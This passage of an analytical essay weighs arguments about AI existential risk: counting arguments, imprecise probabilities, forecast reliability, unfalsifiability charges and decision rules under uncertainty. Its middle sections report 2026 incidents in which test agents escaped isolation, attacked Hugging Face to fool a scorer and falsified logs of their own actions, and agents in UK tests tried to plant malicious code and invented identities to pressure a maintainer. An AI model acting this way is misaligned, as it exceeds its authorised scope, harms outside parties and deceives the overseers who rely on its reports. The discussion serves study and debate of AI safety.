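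An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which the same commenter cited, partly supports each side. They trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to go right rather than to get the coin, so it did pick up a goal its designers hadn't intended. But when they moved the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training games, the program learned to look for the coin rather than any of the astronomical number of stranger goals that would also have fitted those games.

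Nobody knows whether this test would work on a system capable of scheming. Such a system could have almost any goal and still go for the coin whenever it thought developers were watching, so moving the coin might not reveal its real goal. But deception takes extra computation, because the system has to track both the truth and its cover story, and training may favour systems that don't deceive. A third commenter, who thinks counting arguments carry some weight, made both points and conceded that counting arguments provide negligible evidence about systems that can't scheme in this way.

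#### The 2026 exchange

The dispute returned in May 2026 with a post called *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. It begins with a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889, about a circle and a triangle with equal sides whose corners touch the circle. If a straight line is drawn at random from one point on the circle to another, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how the line is drawn, which "at random" doesn't specify. Choosing the two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

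The post applies this to AI. A future AI system will be extremely complicated, and describing it by its "goals" simplifies it, much as a flat map simplifies the globe. A Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. Similarly, the share of possible minds that look dangerous depends on how people simplify them.

A commenter replied that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any such map, unless whoever made the map used very specific information to enlarge that share. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection. The commenter then imagined an enormous network and every possible combination of its internal settings, and argued that some combinations would be superintelligent, but surely only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

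The author found this more reasonable but answered it with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would give it legs. Yet evolution gave many intelligent animals legs, because legs help animals move around on land. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a similar comparison with creationists, who count the possible proteins and conclude that working ones could never have evolved, leaving out natural selection. But natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, and it doesn't follow that training favours AI systems that leave people in control. The post's author admits that nobody really knows how hard it is to build a process that reliably favours such systems.

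By the end, the two disagreed less than it had first seemed. The commenter said that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the initial odds, and gave a made-up example in which a tiny chance of friendliness rose to about 50% after training. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it reflects how developers actually train systems.

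#### What the argument needs

Bayes' rule shows how much the probability of a safe goal depends on training. Suppose there are a million possible goals and ten of them are safe. If all are equally probable, the odds of a safe one are 1 to 99,999. If training makes each safe goal a thousand times as probable as each dangerous one, the probability of a safe goal is still only about 1%. If the factor is a million, the odds become about 10 to 1, or 91%. In the addition experiment, training favoured the right answer by vastly more than a factor of a million, so a factor that large is not implausible.

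Defenders of the counting argument can put the burden of proof on sceptics only after they say what they are counting, explain why their weights resemble those of real training, and show that dangerous goals keep a large share after the weighting. They also need a reason to think that the goals they call dangerous really are, since an AI that wanted something slightly different from what its developers wanted, or wanted only something small and local, might do no great harm.

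Because of the unweighted count, a sceptic still can't assume that a very intelligent system will share human values just because humans do. A sceptic who expects training to produce safe goals needs separate support for that view. The success of networks at addition provides only a little, because developers can check a sum but may not be able to check what a system would do once it had enough power to ignore them.

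### Refusing to give a single number

If neither indifference nor counting supplies a probability, perhaps nobody should state one. Philosophers who take this view often use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The committee thinks one event more probable than another only if all its members do.

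Suppose an urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red marble is 1/3, while the probability of drawing a blue one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The principle of indifference would assign 1/3 to blue as well, which hides the fact that only the figure for red is based on knowing how many marbles are that color. Many people prefer to bet on red, and they can express why by assigning blue the full range of probabilities instead of a single number.

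When evidence arrives, every member of the committee updates by Bayes' rule. This can go badly wrong. Take a coin of unknown bias and let each committee member start out as though they had already seen $a$ heads and $b$ tails. After $n$ real flips with $s$ heads, that member's probability of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{s+a}{n+a+b}.$$

If the coin then lands heads on 50 of 100 flips, a member who started with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail puts the chance of heads at 50%. But a member who started with a million imaginary heads and one tail still puts it at 99.995%, and one who started with a million tails and one head puts it at 0.005%. If the committee includes every possible opinion, some members will always have started with enough imaginary flips to outweigh the real ones. The committee's range therefore stays at essentially 0% to 100% however many times the coin is flipped,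 which philosophers call belief inertia.

Excluding stubborn members narrows the range, but it requires a cutoff that the evidence doesn't supply. If no member may start with more than ten imaginary flips, the range after those 100 real flips is about 45% to 55%. No evidence supports choosing ten, though, and people adopted the set because they wanted their beliefs to reflect only the evidence. Vallinder argues that the problem affects almost every belief, and that escaping it means accepting that the choice of starting set is largely subjective. Bradley (2022) disagrees, arguing in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoids the problem.

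A milder version affects estimates of AI risk even if nobody is that stubborn. Suppose a committee's estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from 0.1% to 50%, and all its members agree that some new evidence is ten times more probable if the danger is real. The range becomes roughly 1% to 91%. The highest odds are still 999 times the lowest, because every member multiplied their odds by ten. Evidence pointing the other way would lower both ends of the range but leave that ratio unchanged. The ratio would shrink only if the members disagreed about how strong the evidence is, and in a direction that brought their odds closer together.

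The commenter in the 2026 exchange argued that everyone has a probability, because he thought everyone would take a bet on a separate world that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone there and costs one cent if it does. But taking the bet shows only that a person gives survival a better chance than about 1 in 100 billion. This rules out complete ignorance, with a range from 0% to 100%, but is compatible with any narrower range that starts above that figure.

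Using a range is more honest than inventing a precise number, but it doesn't help either side claim the default. A concerned person who quotes only 50% and a sceptic who quotes only 0.1% both leave out most of what the committee believes.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than asking for ranges and want governments to stop relying on estimates of AI existential risk altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody has a suitable reference class or model, and that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's strong feeling. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. Scientists can supply such evidence for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts from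 which to estimate how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests.

Estimates of AI risk have no comparable basis and vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor put the difference at a factor of 100 or more.

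We also can't use forecasters' track records to decide whose guess to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never reports less than 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. But if true probabilities are spread evenly, the two forecasters differ on only about 1% of events, and then only slightly. To be 95% sure of telling them apart, we would have to score about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Understating a risk is easy to detect, because under the first rule a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suspect that unsure forecasters lean towards higher figures.

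They accept that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside. They argue that because people use high estimates to justify restrictions, "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". A reasonable person could adopt this rule, but like the presumption of innocence, it concerns what to do by default, not how dangerous AI is. It also assumes that building AI needs no justification, which is part of the dispute.

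Narayanan and Kapoor then recommend that governments reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, makes the same point in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She notes that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one, and that policy advice always relies on some model of what will happen, whether or not anyone writes it down.

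Hickman thinks probability estimates are useful even without a good reference class. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers printed confident and contradictory articles about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. This example shows how probability estimates can help people combine confusing news, but it doesn't show that forecasters can do the same for extinction, because wars are much more common than encounters with a superintelligence.

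One of Hickman's own examples contains a mistake that is helpful to her case. She imagines a sceptic who puts AI risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers can't all be right. The cyberattack alone contributes

$$1\% \times 0.1\% = 0.001\%,$$

or ten in a million, which is already ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried", nobody could have spotted the inconsistency. So a guess in the form of a number may be useful for checking a person's reasoning even if it is too unreliable to justify a law.

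Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers raised a problem with both high and low estimates. An asteroid estimate normally describes what would happen if nobody tried to deflect the asteroid. AI has no equivalent estimate, because companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product. A forecaster who says 1% may mean 1% given a great deal of future safety work, and if so, a government can't use the figure to argue that the work is unnecessary.

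Rejecting all these estimates, including the sceptics', leaves governments without a trustworthy figure, which is different from having a low one. Some people, including the economist Tyler Cowen, treat such radical uncertainty as a reason to carry on with AI, and others treat it as a reason to stop. Either conclusion needs a further premise about what to do when nobody knows, because ignorance removes the grounds for confidence in both safety and doom without making either the default.

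## What the behaviour of present AI systems adds

Even if the two sides can't agree on a starting probability, new evidence might bring them closer, and most of it has to come from AI systems that already exist. Many sceptics find this evidence reassuring because millions of people use these systems every day and hardly anyone encounters one that is trying to destroy humanity.

### The charge that the theory cannot fail

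Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use this fact against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. According to the book, present training methods produce systems whose preferences differ greatly from human ones, and once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want. Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can provide evidence from a hostile superintelligence. But since the theory is about present training methods, they think it should predict something about the systems those methods have already produced. They think the most natural prediction is that people would catch AI systems plotting against them, which rarely if ever happens.

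Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system's friendly words are poor evidence, because developers trained it until it produced them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. They say the cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but it would be silly to believe that without specific evidence. But people trust the cookies because they have long experience of coworkers who could have poisoned them and didn't, and AI systems have no such record of holding great power without abusing it.

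The more serious complaint is that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second. The complaint holds if good behaviour in the first period shows nothing and nobody survives to record bad behaviour in the second.

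Barnett and colleagues don't believe there is a sharp line between AI systems that people can easily shut down and ones that can take over the world. They point out that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice problems and correct them. They say this approach has already worked for OpenAI, whose models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

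### What the replies leave open to test

*The Problem*, an essay first posted in February 2025 by Soares's institute, MIRI, argues that an AI system's good behaviour now shows little about how it would behave if it could take control. Giving somebody power in a board game while they know you are watching won't show you whether they would abuse great power. Similarly, a system with no real chance of taking control has little reason to try, whatever it wants. Sceptics and people concerned about the risk should therefore both expect today's chatbots to be polite, so that politeness shouldn't change either group's view.

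A commenter on the Mechanize essay adds that researchers who do produce harmful behaviour in a model often hear that the test was artificial. Such tests are only meant to show that the behaviour is possible.

MIRI's reply would fully protect the theory if AI systems went straight from being too weak to try anything to being too skilled to get caught. Between those two points, a system could see an opportunity and bungle it, and MIRI expects this to happen. MIRI writes in the essay that the first systems to notice they are in training and plot to deceive their evaluators are bad at it, and that such problems will "predictably become more serious" as capability grows. MIRI also expects systems to pursue goals more stubbornly as they get better at long tasks.

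These predictions concern systems weaker than humans, and they could have turned out false. If successive models had become much better at long projects while staying within the limits set for them more and more reliably, even in settings that looked unmonitored, that would have been evidence against MIRI's account of how training works.

However, someone who doesn't expect extinction could have made similar predictions. Another commenter on the Mechanize essay recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Computer scientists have known for decades that learning systems exploit gaps in their instructions, so MIRI gets little credit for predicting more of this. The claim that extinction will follow remains untested. The forum post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential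 risks by misaligned* accepts that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. Both problems are still reasons to be less confident in those arguments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) on a set of computer security problems. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents seemed to want.

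Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They soon found a way to cheat, but believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer did not check for cheating, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' work, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, while 21 showed a wish to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

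The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it regarded this as manipulation. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. About 7% of the agents in the data falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators saw were small trials aimed at the scorer, and signs of agents trying to deceive people were rare and weak.

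The agents gathered access and resources only to pass a test. MIRI's argument doesn't require a system to want power for its own sake, because access and resources are useful for almost any goal. It is unknown what the agents would have done with a larger goal or a better opportunity. The investigation did not cover whether they would have caused worse harm in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

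Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed beforehand that a few agents had broken out separately to steal answers. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This judgement about how far the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness had come is hard to check. One reader listed several ways a takeover might happen and thought that most would not be available within six months.

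Cotra's forecast is easier to check. She wrote in August 2026 that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. She thinks they could then use it to influence later models and eventually control the company. Barnett and colleagues ask for dated predictions like this, although checking this one would require testing what agents can do. She also warns that future agents may cover their tracks better, so there may be no other warning as clear as this one. If she's right, a year without visible incidents would be weaker evidence that her forecast was wrong.

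### Tests in Britain and ratings in California

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that agents in one of its own security tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

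In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI says this kind of deception had until recently been largely theoretical. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

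AISI had made such behaviour easier by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. It hadn't told the agents not to manipulate people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that the task had no permitted solution. The prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs an agent acted this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such behaviour "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted rather than a bid for power.

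Suppose a company shelves a new model because internal tests show that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Either side of the debate could cite this decision, because the problem had not gone away but the company found it before releasing the model.

Anthropic's assessments of its own models are more reassuring. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published four days before AISI discovered its incident, reports no new concerning alignment properties. It also says that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time, posed "very low" alignment risk. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the same rating, but says that the risk is higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic rated the later Claude Opus 5.5 "low", which is a higher level of risk if the company used the same scale. These ratings suggest that the risk is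 small but growing. Anthropic also reports that AI systems working as automated researchers have mitigated alignment failures, which supports the hope that AI will help to make AI safe, at least where people can already detect and measure the failures.

Anthropic is judging its own products. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the company's openness about an earlier model but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than its methods warrant. The paper doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

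### What each side had said beforehand

MIRI's essay and the Mechanize essay both appeared before the incidents of July 2026, so we can compare what they said with what happened.

| Expectation | Who held it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Systems pursue goals more stubbornly as they get better at long tasks | MIRI | Fits both July incidents |
| Systems become more deceptive as they become more capable, but are clumsy at first | MIRI | Fits the British case; OpenAI's agents mostly tried to fool a scorer |
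| The most plausible risks have precedents in existing systems, such as cheating on tests | Barnett and colleagues | Fits the Hugging Face break-in |
| People notice problems while systems are still weak enough to correct | Barnett and colleagues | People noticed and stopped the agents; it is too early to say whether the corrections work |
| Misbehaviour looks human, not alien | Barnett and colleagues | Partly fits: agents helped and pressured one another |

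The last row comes from an argument about earlier incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares had seen signs of "alien drives" in models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues replied that people do all of these things. Cotra likewise says that the agents in July pressured each other to make sacrifices "in a very human way". But human-like motives aren't necessarily safe. A reader of the Mechanize essay pointed out that an ordinary selfish person who became superintelligent could be a disaster too.

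Neither side's predictions did badly here. If both theories led people to expect agents that cheat, the incidents are weak evidence for choosing between them.

### One update from two starting points

Suppose that incidents like those of July 2026 had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe this century, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which is weak or moderate evidence. A sceptic who started at 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) would move to odds of 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. A concerned person who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

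The 60% and 20% are invented, and people will disagree about them. The table shows the results for other likelihood ratios.

| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic, starting at 0.1% | Concerned person, starting at 20% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 43% |
| 10 | 1% | 71% |

With a ratio of 3, the gap between the two people's risk estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to about 43, even though they agree completely about the evidence and update correctly. The concerned person's odds remain about 250 times the sceptic's. The sceptic's estimate has tripled, but she can still truthfully say that catastrophe is very unlikely.

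About five independent pieces of evidence of this strength would bring the sceptic to 20% and the concerned person to 98%. But the two July incidents aren't independent, because both involved difficult security tests, some of them apparently impossible, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both. So it would be a mistake to multiply by 3 for each incident, let alone for each of the 700 agents.

A sceptic might choose a ratio close to 1, because agents given impossible tasks and few restrictions could be expected to cheat even if developers go on to solve the problem. A concerned person might choose a higher ratio, because the agents often knew they were overstepping and carried on. Both should also take account of uneventful tests, which get less publicity than break-ins. Nothing of this kind happened in 112 of AISI's 122 runs.

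Surprise can also mislead people here. Cotra was already worried about AI and was still surprised by the scale of the attack. If an event surprises both sides equally, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't favour either side, however dramatic it is.

#### What a quiet year would have shown

On the same numbers, a quiet period would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.5 (40% against 80%), so the concerned person's estimate should have fallen from 20% to 11%. Anyone who raises their estimate to 43% because of the incidents must have been willing to lower it to 11% without them.

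Choosing smaller numbers avoids this. If the incidents had a 6% chance with a catastrophe ahead and a 2% chance otherwise, the ratio is still 3, but a quiet period would have lowered the 20% estimate only to about 19%. But then the theory didn't predict the incidents, since it gave them a 94% chance of not happening. So concerned writers can say that their theory clearly predicted the events of 2026, or that a quiet 2026 would have meant almost nothing, but not both. The unfalsifiability charge seems right that, in general, people should state the chance of an event before it happens.

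Sceptics face the same constraint. Barnett and colleagues count millions of uneventful conversations as evidence against the theory. If those conversations lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, a break-in by hundreds of agents must raise it, at least slightly.

#### The forecasters' test for 2030

The 2030 crux from the 2023 forecasting study requires a finding that AI systems could survive on their own outside the laboratory. The report on the Hugging Face break-in does not contain that finding. Wijk and colleagues answered seven questions about what the agents did and why, but none was about whether the agents could keep themselves running in the outside world. The agents gained resources outside OpenAI, but a large share of them stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

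Cotra's forecast also suggests that she didn't think agents had clearly reached this point by August 2026, since she expected them to need some more months even to hide inside a company. Anyone who thinks the test has been met therefore needs other evidence. MIRI reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed that AI could reach a similar threshold between 2025 and 2028.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

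Empiricists think people should trust observation over theory, especially about something new. The philosopher David Hume argued in the 18th century that we learn what causes what from experience and can't work it out by reasoning alone. On this view, a long argument about how a superintelligence would behave deserves little confidence, even if each step sounds plausible.

Experiments on present AI systems are attractive because they can at least measure how those systems behave, which analogies cannot do. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that the results of training AI are similarly hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that selection could adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture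 that condemns lending money at interest, where the child will very probably condemn it too. A commenter objects that training adjusts all those connections by one simple rule, so developers have much less fine control than Barnett and colleagues imply. These comparisons all sound reasonable, but none of them reveals how far a trained system's goals will be from the intended ones.

But Hume also pointed out that experience alone can't prove that new cases will resemble old ones. Someone who expects a superintelligence to behave like today's systems needs a reason to think the differences between them don't matter, and that reason is itself a theory. Sandberg's conditions apply here too. Evidence carries over if the result changes smoothly, but developers are deliberately changing the circumstances.

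Some evidence of safety depends on a system being weak. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues in part that the model couldn't undermine the company's tests, for reasons that include its limited reliability on complex tasks. That reason gets weaker as models become more reliable, and Anthropic needs others to replace it.

Evidence of danger can also depend on the systems' weakness. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they were wrong about the scorer, and AISI's agents may not have realised that they were dealing with real people. More capable systems might not make these mistakes. But other agents understood that they were exceeding their task and did it anyway, and it is less clear that greater capability would correct that.

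Researchers could learn more by giving the same test to successive generations of models. If models knowingly overstepped more often as they became more capable, that would support MIRI's view. A decline would support the sceptics, provided that the models hadn't simply become better at recognising tests. AISI's results can't show a trend, because they come from a single challenge over a short period.

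Even good results for present models may have little effect on forecasts about superintelligence. Anthropic rates the alignment risk of its present models as low or very low. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. These judgements are compatible because the ratings cover existing models, while Hubinger is worried about superintelligence, which he says Anthropic still has no plan for keeping under human control.

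## Choosing what to do while the probabilities are disputed

Developers and governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone settles how dangerous it is. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people should go ahead with AI development because nobody can know where it will lead. Scott Alexander replied within days that not knowing the outcome is no reason to expect a safe one.

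### Does "we cannot know" support going ahead?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of the changes they would bring, and he thinks people are no better at predicting such changes today. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also thinks that people get more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future, because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a society keeps working.

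Cowen then imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most Americans alive today have lived in physical safety and without truly radical technological change, and he expects this period to end whatever anyone does about AI. He argues that if people are going to face upheaval anyway, they should at least get something for it. He thinks AI could help with other existential risks, and he would rather have the United States lead than China. He sees no chance of an international agreement, so he concludes that "we should take the plunge". He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

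In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Cowen of moving from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, being unable to predict what would happen would not be a reason to think the ship was harmless. Listing a hundred ways the visit could go, only one of them deadly, would not justify putting the danger at 1% either, because anyone could lower that figure by adding more harmless outcomes. Alexander's own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 33%. He also says that a statement about which you know nothing should get a probability of 50%, but this use of the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided.

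Alexander is right that the inference is bad, and Cowen seems to make it when he calls existential risk a distant possibility "just like every other future". But Cowen's answer about the plane is a different argument. It requires only that stopping would do more harm than good, which could be true even if AI isn't safe. One could reply that if everyone has to board some plane eventually, engineers should work on it first. Cowen's answer to that depends on what America's rivals would do in the meantime.

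### Permission as a social rule

A commenter on Richard Ngo's 2023 post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* reads Cowen more charitably. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from uncertainty, to which they can't. The commenter takes Cowen to mean that our civilisation depends on being optimistic about this kind of uncertainty and letting people act on their own judgement, and that we should keep doing what has worked.

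On this reading, Cowen is defending a social rule, which can be good even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a society allows a hundred inventions without demanding proof of safety. Ninety bring a gain of 10 each and ten bring a loss of 20 each, for a net gain of 700. A committee that blocked everything it couldn't vouch for might have prevented the losses, but it would also have prevented most of the gains. The rule also protects people from officials who might block things for bad reasons. The interview description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) includes the complaint that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

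But a society can only add up gains and losses like this if it survives the losses. If each of the hundred inventions has a 1% chance of ending everything, the chance of surviving them all is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

A rule of permission therefore needs an exception for losses that nobody can recover from. Governments already make such exceptions; for example, they let hardly anyone work with live smallpox virus. Sceptics and concerned people can both accept the general rule and still disagree about whether superintelligence should be an exception.

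Ngo was mostly writing about how people talk. When someone says "90% doom", the listener often replies that nobody can predict the future that well, and the two never get round to discussing AI. Ngo suggests saying something like "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", which a listener can discuss whatever they think about unknown unknowns. Another commenter adds that doubting your own model is reassuring only if you have some reason, apart from that model, to feel reassured. This seems right, and it applies to Cowen too, because if nobody can foresee anything, he can't foresee that the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

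### Three rules and one table of losses

An example can show how far decision rules help when the probabilities are disputed. Suppose a government can either let developers proceed towards superintelligence or make them delay, and AI will turn out to be either dangerous or benign. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is benign |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 1,000 | 0 |
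| Delay | 200 | 20 |

Delay removes most of the danger but not all of it. If AI is benign, delay costs 20 because the benefits arrive late.

Someone who is willing to state a probability $p$ of danger can compare expected losses, which are $1000p$ for proceeding and $200p + 20(1-p)$ for delaying. Delay is better if

$$p > \frac{20}{20+800} \approx 2.4\%.$$

The 20 is the cost of a needless delay, and the 800 is what delay saves if AI is dangerous.

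Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses $p$. Maximin means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Here that is delay, which has a worst-case loss of 200, compared with 1,000 for proceeding. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse you did than you could have done in the same circumstances. Proceeding with dangerous AI brings a regret of 800, and delaying benign AI brings a regret of 20, so this rule also favors delay.

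So all three rules favour delay unless $p$ is very low. But suppose benign AI would have cured major diseases, so that the loss from a needless delay is 900 instead of 20.

| Cost of a needless delay | Expected loss | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 20 | Delay if danger is above 2.4% | Delay | Delay |
| 900 | Delay if danger is above 53% | Delay | Proceed |

Now the rules disagree, and each has a problem. With two options and two possible states of the world, minimax regret always gives the same choice as minimising expected loss with a 50% probability of danger. It was meant to avoid probabilities, but using it amounts to assuming even odds, which ignorance doesn't justify. Maximin does ignore probability, but a government that followed it would accept a loss of 900 to guard against a danger with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. Under any of these rules, someone still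 has to estimate how much would be lost by delaying and how much danger the delay would remove.

These estimates of loss can matter more than the disagreement about danger. Suppose $p$ is the final forecast from the 2023 forecasting study, 0.12% for the median sceptic and 20% for the median concerned participant. If a needless delay counts as a loss of 20, the sceptic proceeds and the concerned participant delays. If it counts as a loss of 900, both proceed. If the loss from delay is 20 but the loss from catastrophe is 1,000,000, the threshold for delaying falls to about 0.002% and both delay.

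Cowen's claim that nobody can choose to stand still also has a place in the table. If one country delays while its rivals carry on, its delay might reduce the loss from dangerous AI only from 1,000 to 950. The threshold for delay is then

$$\frac{20}{20+50} \approx 29\%.$$

A delay that every country joined could still be worthwhile if the risk is above 2.4%. At a 10% risk, each country deciding alone would proceed, although all of them would do better to stop together. I think Cowen's case therefore rests less on radical uncertainty than on his political prediction that international agreement is hopeless.

 

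### The precautionary principle

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This only removes one excuse for doing nothing. Hunt and Yampolskiy, writing in Nautilus, apply a much stronger version to AI, one that requires proof of safety first.

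The philosopher Huw Price defends a middle position in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors follow this principle when they investigate many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than investigating a false alarm. Price also describes the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. All seven crew members died.

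NASA would have lost little by waiting for a warmer day to launch Challenger, so this was an easy case for precaution. The AI case is harder because people disagree about how much we would lose by waiting. We can also take a risk seriously on little evidence and still require more before stopping, just as doctors test everyone with suspicious chest pain but operate on only some of them.

Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The median sceptic's 0.12% is 12,000 times higher. But no safety record could show that a superintelligence met this standard. Even for humanity's 300,000 years of survival, Laplace's rule gives an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 300,000. Requiring developers to prove a risk of one in 10 million would in practice be a permanent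 ban, and people who want that should argue for it openly.

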